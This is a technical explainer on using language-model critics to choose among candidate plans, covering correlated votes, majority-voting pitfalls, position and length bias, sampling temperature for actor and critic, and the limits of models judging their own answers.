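The votes are correlated across questions because some questions are easy for the critic and others mislead it. On any single question the votes are independent, since each call to the critic uses the same prompt with a fresh random draw, without access to the other verdicts.

Suppose the critic picks the better plan 80% of the time on two thirds of its choices and 20% of the time on the rest, so it is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five votes is right 65% of the time and a majority of twenty-five 67%. More votes add almost nothing after that, because they only make it more likely that the winner is the plan the critic usually prefers, and on a third of the choices that is the worse plan. On those choices, accuracy falls from 20% with one vote to 6% with five and almost zero with twenty-five. A developer who sees 20 votes out of 25 for one plan can't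 tell whether it is the better plan or one the critic wrongly prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the two premises. The votes are independent on any single question, but the critic may be right less than half the time on that question. The critic may well be right more than half the time averaged over all questions, but then the votes are no longer independent. A later version of the theorem allows for this. More votes still help if the critic's chance of being right is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below by that margin, but accuracy levels off below 100%.

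Without that condition, voting can make the choice less reliable even when the critic is right more than half the time on average. Suppose a critic is always right on 30% of choices and right 45% of the time on the others. A single vote is then right 61.5% of the time. With five votes, accuracy drops to 58%, and it falls toward 30% as more votes are added.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a drop of this kind when models checked the steps of altered maths problems. With majority voting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, fell from 76.3% to 32.0% on one of the checks. Some other setting must also have changed between the two tests, because a majority goes wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong. If 76.3% of the votes are right, the majority must be right on at least 53% of the questions. The paper is still right that voting removes occasional slips and reinforces a consistently wrong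 rule of thumb.

### Voting to accept or reject

A critic can also vote on one candidate at a time, accepting it if most of the verdicts are favourable. The ratio $a/f$ then determines verifier gain, where $a$ is the rate at which the critic accepts right candidates and $f$ is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that extra votes lower the share of accepted candidates that are right exactly when they multiply $f$ by a larger factor than they multiply $a$. This holds when the actor can write any number of candidates.

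He tested the condition on existing verdicts from eight language-model critics, drawing each vote from one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, increasing the number of votes from one to nine raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and the share of problems solved barely changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight critics, so another vote mostly repeated the mistake.

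The same critics behaved differently on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With nine votes, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A developer could not have known from the critics alone which result to expect, but could have found out with a small test on questions with known answers. From 32 samples per question, Iyengar predicted a gain of 4.6 points with 64 candidates. When he used the critics' average error rates and ignored the differences between questions, he predicted 10 points.

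Majority voting is a particularly poor rule for finding errors in proofs. Even a careful critic may miss a subtle gap most of the time, but when it does point to a specific gap, the gap is usually real. Suppose a single reading finds the gap in a flawed proof 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a good proof 2% of the time. A majority of five readings would find the gap only 16% of the time. If any one of the five readings were enough to reject a proof, the critic would catch the flawed proof 83% of the time, but it would also reject about 10% of good proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) proposes rules of this kind. In its early experiments, they kept improving as the number of readings grew, while majority voting had almost no effect.

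### Critics from different developers

If one model keeps making the same mistake, asking other models helps less than one might hope, because different models also share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

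Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than otherwise similar pairs, by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points. High agreement is unsurprising when one model is built from another. Two of Meta's Llama models, one a version of the other that also reads images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99%.

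More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Their regression can't show why. One likely reason is that better models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are on questions where a particular wrong answer is very tempting. Another is that some questions have a wrong answer key, so two good models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. If the first reason is the main one, panels of critics may become less useful as models improve.

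Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent voters of the same quality would have been about 94% accurate, but the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member alone 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

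Some of the questions are open to dispute, so the majority answer of 100 people may not always be correct. But the result was similar on 1,000 pairs of answers with firmer labels, where the panel was worth two independent votes and scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. Using one model per developer and asking the models to reason before voting each made the panel's votes slightly less independent. Rewording the prompt made no real difference.

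A correlation of 0.39 is still much lower than the 0.66 to 0.97 that Yang and colleagues found when one model voted repeatedly, although the tasks differed. So a developer who has a budget for five votes but can't tell which critic is best should probably spread the votes over several models. But if labelled examples show that one critic is clearly better than the rest, adding weaker critics can dilute its vote.

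### The order of the candidates

A vote prompt has to list the candidates in some order, and the order affects the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four critics 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and required them to pick one from each pair. When the order was reversed, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the other summary in 24% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%.

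The effect varies widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 critics, including the leading models of April 2026, on pairs of chatbot answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased critic would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the critics might do better with it on.

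Position bias also has no fixed direction to correct for. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed with the order of the candidates. The model favoured the second candidate in 794 of these and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate in 21 of 29 tasks. That sample is small, but it suggests that the direction depends on the task and prompt as well as the model.

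#### Shuffling before each vote

Shuffling the candidates before every vote turns a steady bias into random noise, which voting can average out. Suppose a critic picks the better of two plans 75% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. If the order stays fixed, a majority of twenty-five votes is right more than 99% of the time when the better plan is first but only 31% of the time when it is second, which averages 65% if both orders are equally likely. With a fresh shuffle before each vote, every vote is right 60% of the time, and the majority of twenty-five is right 85% of the time.

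The program has to translate each choice back to the original candidate before it counts, since "plan 2" means something different in every vote.

In their final GenSelect tests, Toshniwal and colleagues ran the whole knockout 32 times, shuffling the 64 solutions each time, and returned the most common of the 32 chosen answers. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.1% of the problems this way, compared with 84.0% for a majority vote on the answers, and QwQ-32B solved 73.0%, compared with 68.4%. But QwQ reached 72.3% with one run and 73.4% with eight, so it solved one fewer of the 256 problems with 32 runs than with eight. For 31 problems, the pool contained a right solution but the 32 runs still returned a wrong answer. Shuffling doesn't help with those, because the critic picks the wrong solution for some reason other than its position.

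Value prompts have a similar problem because they list the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models favour scores at particular places in that list. When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also changes the results. A few random reorderings reduced the error for most models, but agreement with human ratings improved mainly for models that had a strong bias to begin with.

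### Length, style and labels

Reordering the list of candidates doesn't change their length or style. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that no amount of additional data can remove a critic's preference for long answers, and that correcting it requires a statistical model of the bias.

Older research found that critics strongly preferred longer answers, but recent measurements differ on how much of that preference remains. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the critic's choice, and the correlation was at most 0.01 for any of the 21 critics. Yang and colleagues added a generic string of padding to one of the answers. Their measure of bias towards the padded answer was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The two results are compatible because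 a correlation across ordinary answers mixes length with everything else that differs between them, whereas the padding test changes only the length and uses deliberately difficult questions. The padding test is closer to the situation of a developer whose actor tends to write padded plans.

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a critic that could overrule the majority's choice among candidate workflows, which are plans whose steps call software tools. The critic corrected 90 wrong majority choices but overturned 175 right ones. Its replacement had more steps than the majority's choice in 53% of the cases where it overturned a right choice, compared with 28% of its corrections.

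The simplest remedy is to make the candidates look alike before the critic sees them. A developer can ask the actor for plans of a fixed length and format, or have one model rewrite them all. Toshniwal and colleagues tried something similar in early experiments, replacing QwQ's summaries of its solutions with another model's, and saw a modest benefit. Rewriting can remove a detail that made a plan better, and a critic that ignores style may still miss substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), critics scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, but 0.319 for changing it after a small edit that should.

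Hiding labels means removing anything that reveals where a candidate came from, such as a model's name or "current best plan". Yang and Hou (2026) did this in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, where three critics, including GPT-5.6 Sol, rechecked 164 maths answers that an automatic checker had failed to mark as correct. The critics saw the problem, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, but not which model had written it or the other critics' verdicts. All three judged all 100 control items correctly, and they gave identical verdicts on 91% of the full set.

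The voting rule changed how many of the 164 answers were accepted as correct, from 118 when all three critics had to agree to 134 when two were enough. The recheck also reversed a comparison between two model families. Qwen had led by 7.9 points, but DeepSeek led by 6.9 after the recheck, partly because the critics had rechecked a much larger share of DeepSeek's answers. Even without labels, a model may recognise and favour its own writing.

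### Asking again and replacing the critic

Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. The rate was only 4% to 6% for the typical task but above 20% for about 28% of tasks. He had chosen pairs of similar quality, so the models would probably disagree with themselves less often when one answer is clearly better.

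Matching the 50-vote majority 95% of the time took 11 votes on average, and 15 on the least stable tasks. These are the numbers of votes needed to find out what the critic prefers, and its preference may be wrong. They also apply to one wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority choice in a quarter of the cases tested. Varying both the wording and the order between votes would stop one phrasing from deciding the outcome.

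Larger models can be unstable too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of three models on a set of chatbot answers, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of them. Norman and colleagues found much higher repeatability, about 0.94 out of 1 on average, with the temperature set to zero.

A critic that always chose the first candidate would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B came close to this, with the highest repeatability in that study (0.992) and the strongest order bias. So a developer who compares critics only by asking each the same question twice may choose the worst one.

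Replacing the critic with a newer or larger model changes its verdicts in ways that are hard to predict. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46% with 1.7 billion parameters to 62% with 4 billion, but on another benchmark the 32-billion-parameter version was no better than the smallest. Four successive MiniMax releases showed no reliable improvement, and no model came first on all four benchmarks. Norman and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 critics on a test of human preferences but 20th on a test of correctness.

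*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a new critic that is simply stricter from one that ranks the candidates differently. A developer can adjust the scores in the first case, but no adjustment of the old scores will work in the second. The paper recommends keeping a fixed set of examples and running the new critic on them first. This matters most for depth-first search, which prunes any state that scores at or below a threshold. If the new critic scores every state slightly lower, the same threshold will prune good branches, and a vote prompt given to the same model would not reveal the change.

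## How sampling temperature affects the candidates and the votes

Repeated votes from one critic differ because the software picks each token at random, and the temperature controls how random that pick is. The actor's temperature likewise affects how much its candidates differ. A developer can set the two temperatures separately, but Yao and colleagues used 0.7 for both roles, and Toshniwal and colleagues used 0.6 for both in GenSelect. Neither paper compares its temperature with other values.

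### From scores to probabilities

At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and then turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. At temperature $T$, a token that scores one point more than another is $e^{1/T}$ times as likely, which is 4.2 times at $T = 0.7$, 2.7 at $T = 1$ and 1.6 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding.

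Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each one begins a different plan.

| Temperature | Plan with score 2 | Plan with score 1 | Plan with score 0 | Five samples all the same | Different plans in five samples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 13% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 4% | 2.5 |

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. With top-p set to 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. At a temperature of 0.7, the first two plans already reach 95.6%, so the third can never appear. At a temperature of 1, they reach only 91%, so the third can still appear. Toshniwal and colleagues combined their temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which makes their candidates less varied than the temperature alone would suggest.

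### Variety and quality in the actor's candidates

If all five candidates are the same plan, the critic has nothing to choose between. In the example, this happens 27% of the time at a temperature of 0.7.

A higher temperature can help when the actor's most likely plan is bad. If only the third most likely plan works, five samples include it 20% of the time at temperature 0.7, 38% at 1 and 64% at 2. If the most likely plan is the good one, five samples include it at least 97% of the time at all three temperatures, so raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2 only increases the share of bad plans in the pool, from 23% to 49%.

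#### Different words, same plan

Real plans run to hundreds of tokens, so two samples almost never match word for word, but five differently worded plans can still share one strategy. For the shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount, "multiply 80 by 1.2" and "add a fifth to the sale price" are the same mistake, so a critic that sees only those two plans can't choose a correct one.

A developer measuring how varied the candidates are should therefore count distinct strategies rather than distinct texts. In Game of 24 a program can compare the numbers left after each equation, and in maths problems it can compare final answers. For plans and essays, a person or a model has to group the candidates.

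#### Why too high a temperature fails

At most points in a text, a few tokens make sense and tens of thousands don't. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) uses a toy model of this, with ten good tokens that score around 0 and 30,000 bad ones that score −10. If the good tokens all score exactly 0, the chance of picking a bad one is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.7, 12% at 1 and 42% at 1.2. Real models usually stay coherent at a temperature of 1, so the exact figures don't apply to them, but the chance rises steeply with temperature because there are so many bad tokens.

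In the toy model, each mistake also makes another more likely. A 10% chance of a bad token rises to 19% after one bad token and 34% after two in a row.

To look for this in real models, Du and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when the probabilities for the next token are more spread out. As they raised the temperature, entropy grew slowly and then jumped. When they made the model follow the text from greedy decoding instead of its own samples, entropy stayed low at the same temperatures. So the jump came mostly from the strange text the model had already written, and only a small part came from dividing the scores by a larger number.

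#### Temperature and the number of samples

Du and colleagues then compared temperatures on 200 competition maths problems, scored by majority answer, and 100 programming problems, counted as solved if any program passed the tests. They tried 13 models on each set, with 128 samples per problem. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on average when they all used the same fixed temperature instead of each model's best one.

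| Temperature | Maths, answer majority | Programming, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Too little randomness hurt programming most, where one correct program among 128 is enough and duplicates don't help. The two columns differ in task and models as well as in the selection rule, so comparing them doesn't isolate the rule's effect. But in a separate calculation on maths problems, Du and colleagues also settled on a temperature 0.1 higher for best-of-n than for majority voting.

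The best temperature rose with the number of samples but changed little beyond 32 samples. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) also reports that the best temperature depends on the number of votes. This suggests that a tree search with five candidates per state should use a lower temperature than a program that samples a hundred solutions.

The best temperature also depended on the model. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, came within two points of its best maths score only between 0.3 and 0.7, while one model trained on maths solutions did so anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. All of these models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and came out before reasoning models were common, so these ranges may not hold for current models.

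#### When temperature changes the majority answer

Best-of-n can succeed if any one sample is right, but a majority vote needs the right answer to be the most common. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that there is no systematic reason for more varied sampling to improve a majority vote, and that it can make the vote worse by spreading the samples over more answers.

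Yet *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports that a higher temperature helped voting on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions. It lowered the accuracy of a single answer but raised the accuracy of the most common answer among three or more. These results are compatible because three answers sampled at a low temperature are often identical, so the vote is little more accurate than one answer.

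A higher temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it can also change which answer is most common, because several routes can lead to the same answer. Suppose the actor can start the shirt problem in three ways. Adding 20% to the sale price has a score of 2 and leads to $96. Dividing by 0.8 and setting up an equation each have a score of 1.5, and both lead to $100. At a temperature of 0.5, 58% of samples end in $96, so a majority vote over many samples returns the wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, 55% end in $100, and the vote returns the right answer. If the highest-scoring route had been correct and the other two had shared a mistake, the same increase in temperature would have changed the vote from right to wrong.

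*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require picking a single temperature. The method samples answers at several temperatures, up to a maximum number of rounds, and finds the most common answer at each. Once every temperature has a clear enough winner, it stops sampling and takes a vote among the winners.

### Changing the temperature during the search

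In 2024, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *T² of Thoughts*, tried adjusting the temperature as the tree grows. The name is short for Temperature Tree. After each step, the program compares the newest score $x_n$ with the best earlier score in the same tree and the best in any tree:

$$T_n = T_{n-1} + \alpha\,(\text{best in this tree} - x_n) + \alpha\,(\text{best in any tree} - x_n)$$

Lower and upper limits keep the result in a sensible range. The rule comes from particle swarm optimization, a method in which many searchers adjust their course using both their own best result and the group's. The experiments used only one tree, though, so its best result and the group's were the same.

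The constant $\alpha$ was 0.1 for Game of 24 and −0.005 for creative writing. Because the signs differ, a score below the earlier best raises the temperature in Game of 24, so the actor tries more varied equations, but lowers it in creative writing. If the best earlier score in creative writing were 70 out of 100 and the new one 60, the temperature would drop from its starting value of 0.7 to 0.6. Cai and colleagues explain that weak plans need more consistency, while strong ones leave room for creativity. That is plausible, but the two experiments tested opposite rules.

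With GPT-4, the adaptive tree solved 80% of 50 Game of 24 puzzles. The paper gives 74% for the ordinary tree in its table and 72% in its text, so the adaptive tree's lead is three or four puzzles, which could easily be chance. The 74% and the other comparison figures also match those Yao and colleagues reported for a different set of 100 puzzles, so the two trees may have been tested on different puzzles.

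The creative-writing results are somewhat stronger. Readers preferred the adaptive tree's passage in 20 of 50 pairs and the ordinary tree's in 9. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the writer, the split was 24 to 7. Cai and colleagues also tried a random temperature between 0 and 1 at each step, which scored 65.3 out of 100, below both the fixed temperature (67.6) and the adaptive rule (71.6).

### The critic's temperature

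At a temperature of zero, a critic gives nearly the same reply every time, so five votes give the program little more information than one. If the token for plan A scores 0.4 points more than the token for plan B, A always wins all five votes, as it would if the gap were 0.01 or 10.

At a temperature of 1, each vote goes to plan A 60% of the time, so by Condorcet's formula the majority of five votes picks A 68% of the time. More votes bring this closer to 100%, but a single vote at temperature 0 already picks A every time. If the critic only names a plan, the higher temperature adds noise and the extra votes remove it. If plan B is better, a single vote at temperature 0 picks the wrong plan, and so does the majority at temperature 1 given enough votes.

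A split vote carries some information, because 13 votes to 12 shows that the critic is only slightly more likely to choose A. This helps when the search keeps several states and has to rank them.

Higher temperatures can help more when the critic writes an analysis before its verdict, because the analyses then differ between samples, and in one sample the critic may notice an error that it misses in another. As with the three routes in the shirt problem, the most common verdict over many analyses can differ from the verdict that follows the single most likely analysis.

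Even so, with more votes, the winner tends to be the critic's favourite, the answer it is most likely to choose at that temperature. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if the favourite's expected share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by $\gamma$, the chance that $K$ votes return any other answer is at most $(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$, where $m$ is the number of possible answers. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee, which holds whether or not the favourite is correct.

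#### An experiment with the critic alone

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, varied the critic's temperature while keeping the candidates the same. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question has four answers, one of them correct. The critic, GPT-5.4, wrote a short explanation for each answer and then scored the answer from 1 to 10. The critic was right if the correct answer scored higher than the other three.

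| Critic's temperature | One score per answer | Average of eight scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |

With one score per answer, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature tested. With eight scores, the gain at a temperature of 1 was about twice the gain at zero. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores.

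Some of this gain comes from breaking ties, which counted as wrong choices. At a temperature of 1, the share of ties fell from 20.4% with one score to 4.5% with eight. A program that picked at random among the tied answers would get some right without extra calls, so it would gain less than 9.8 points from the other seven scores.

Repeated scoring also did not change the critic's criteria. When Lail and Markham added one sentence to the critic's prompt on what matters for that type of question, accuracy with eight scores rose from 81.5% to 83.6%. The scores for one answer varied as much as before, so the added sentence must have improved the judgment itself.

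They had switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, which they note may itself reduce the noise and leave less for repeated scoring to fix.

#### Varying the two roles separately

Du and colleagues varied the actor's temperature without a critic, and Lail and Markham varied the critic's temperature without an actor. Neither study shows whether the best temperature for one role depends on the temperature of the other.

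*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) contains the closest test of temperature inside a tree search. Its search has no critic and ranks states by the probability the actor gave them. Pendurkar and Sharon kept the actor's temperature at 0.8 and varied only the temperature in the formula that turns scores into rankings. They used a model with 3 billion parameters, and the task was to rearrange stacked blocks in four steps.

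At a temperature of 0.01, the search settled early on the most likely path. It led after 5 seconds, with 4.5% of problems solved, but levelled off at about 8.5%. Temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 started slower and reached 10.5% to 12% after 20 seconds. At 2, the search was spread over too many paths and solved only about 2%. These are low scores from a small model, but they show that the temperature for writing thoughts need not be the best one for ranking them.

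### Reading the probability of "Yes"

A program can score a plan without sampling verdicts by asking the critic whether the plan is right and reading the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes". Toshniwal and colleagues describe this as a common way to score solutions, although they sampled several written verdicts in their own tests.

If the probability of "Yes" is 60%, five sampled verdicts estimate it with a standard error of 22 points, and a hundred verdicts still leave an error of 5 points. Reading the probability directly gives the exact figure in one call, which also separates close candidates. With sampling, the program would need about 1,200 verdicts on each plan before the gap between one at 62% and one at 58% was twice its standard error.

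Reading the probability of "Yes" helps less when the critic reasons first. Once the critic has written "step 3 is wrong", that probability is close to zero and reflects only that one analysis. The program still has to sample several analyses, and it can average the probabilities at the end of each. Reading the probability also doesn't remove bias, since a critic that wrongly prefers long plans will give them a higher probability.

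Some providers restrict access to these figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, returns token probabilities only when its reasoning is off.

### Why replies differ at temperature zero

In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight scores at a temperature of zero gave a 4.6-point gain. Averaging identical scores would gain nothing, so the scores must have differed, which means the model did not always choose the top token. Lail and Markham attribute this to the graphics processors that run the model and to the lack of a seed, a setting that would make the random choices repeatable.

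Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into many pieces, and the order in which it combines them can vary from one call to the next. If two tokens have almost the same score, the resulting tiny difference can change which token ranks first, and therefore the rest of the reply.

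The model behind the service can change too. Lail and Markham warn that Azure, the Microsoft cloud service they used, can silently switch between deployments. A developer who needs identical verdicts should store them, because asking again may give a different one even at a temperature of zero.

### Models that fix the temperature

Developers can no longer choose the temperature on several leading reasoning models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out the sampling settings temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values make the request fail. The change came with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter ignores these settings for that model, so a program that sets the temperature to 0.7 will run without an error but at some other temperature.

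OpenAI has similar limits. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got the reply "Only the default (1) value is supported." A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The temperature test on GPT-5.4 also had reasoning off, so its results may not describe the model as most people use it. Developers who run open models such as QwQ-32B themselves can still set any temperature.

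At a fixed temperature of 1, the replies are still random, so five separate calls will produce five different texts. But the developer can't raise the temperature when the candidates are too alike or lower it when they are poor, and has to change something else instead.

#### Other sources of variety

The simplest alternative is the propose prompt of Yao and colleagues, which asks for several candidates in one call. In the three-plan example, one call should produce all three plans at any temperature if the model follows the instruction, whereas five separate calls at 0.7 produce an average of 1.8 of them. Long plans may not all fit into one reply, so a developer can ask for a list of one-line approaches and expand each in a separate call.

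Different prompts can also steer the actor towards different strategies, such as solving a problem algebraically or working backwards from the answer. Unlike a higher temperature, this changes the strategy without making every later token more random. Some of the strategies will suit the problem badly, which does little harm if a good critic chooses among the results but can hurt a majority vote.

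Candidates can also come from several models. Different models often make the same mistakes, so adding another model increases variety less than one might expect. Using a second model for a few of the calls may still help when the first actor keeps proposing the same strategy, because the critic needs only one good candidate.

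## When the actor and the critic are the same model

Each extra model in a search adds cost and work, so developers often use one model in both roles. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge thoughts that GPT-4 had written, and Toshniwal and colleagues had QwQ-32B choose among its own solutions. Self-evaluation helped in both cases. In other experiments, models judged their own answers so badly that they would have done better without a critic.

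### The argument that checking is easier

Self-evaluation can help because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes one look at each row, column and box. If language models are also better at checking than solving, and a model checks its own answers as well as it would check anyone else's, then a model that usually fails to solve a problem can still choose well, because it only has to write a right answer occasionally and recognize it.

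Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it, though. To confirm that a novelist was born in Lisbon, a critic needs the same fact the actor needed. Lu and colleagues found that critics helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school and competition maths than on questions about facts or specialised science. Matrix multiplication can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, but this helps only if the model comes up with the method. Lu and colleagues classed it among the tasks where checking offers no shortcut.

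In a tree search, the critic mostly judges unfinished work, which is harder to check than a finished answer. Confirming that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) equals 24 takes simple arithmetic, but deciding whether 4, 4 and 10 can still make 24 means solving a smaller puzzle. Essay plans are hard to check at every stage.

Also, what is easy for a computer program is not always easy for a language model. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. A program can check a colouring by going through the links once, but no known algorithm quickly finds one for every large network. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that this difference need not apply to a language model. If the model mostly retrieves something similar to text from its training, its accuracy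 depends on what that text contained, not on how many steps a program would need. Textbooks contain many more worked solutions than careful refutations of wrong ones, so a model could even be better at solving than at checking.

The objection is strongest when the critic gives a quick verdict. A critic that writes out every step of a check is carrying out the algorithm, though imperfectly, and should get some of the benefit. Experiments since 2023 support both claims.

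### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues chose tasks where a program can check both the answers and the critic's judgments. They gave GPT-4 a hundred problems in each of four domains. The Game of 24 puzzles were the same hundred that Yao and colleagues had used. The other domains were graph colouring, Blocksworld, where the answer is a plan for rearranging stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the words replaced so that an action might be called "succumb".

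GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a second call to GPT-4 checked it. If the critic accepted it, that answer was the output. If not, the criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with a sound checker. They then removed the feedback as well, so GPT-4 answered the same prompt again until the checker accepted an answer.

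| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound checker that names the first error | Sound checker, 15 separate guesses | Sound checker, 25 separate guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four tasks when it critiqued its own answers than it did with its first answer. The differences in Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were only a few problems, but the drop in graph colouring was far too large to be chance. A sound checker raised the score on all four tasks.

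The researchers also measured the critic's errors on separate sets of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In a graph colouring test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its verdicts were still right 72% of the time because most of the colourings were wrong. Rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

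In an earlier paper on the same task, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that GPT-4 wrote a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 runs, but the critic recognized none of them. In 39 of those runs, the critic claimed that two points of the same colour were linked when they weren't, and the actor then tried to fix a mistake that didn't exist. In the remaining run, the correct colouring came in the last round, so it became the output only because there were no rounds left.

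#### A puzzle about Game of 24

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because the critic's error rates there look good enough to help. If the actor is right 5% of the time and the critic accepts 79.3% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones, about 29% of the accepted answers should be right. The real figure would be lower because puzzles differ in difficulty, but it should still be well above 5%, whereas GPT-4 scored 3%.

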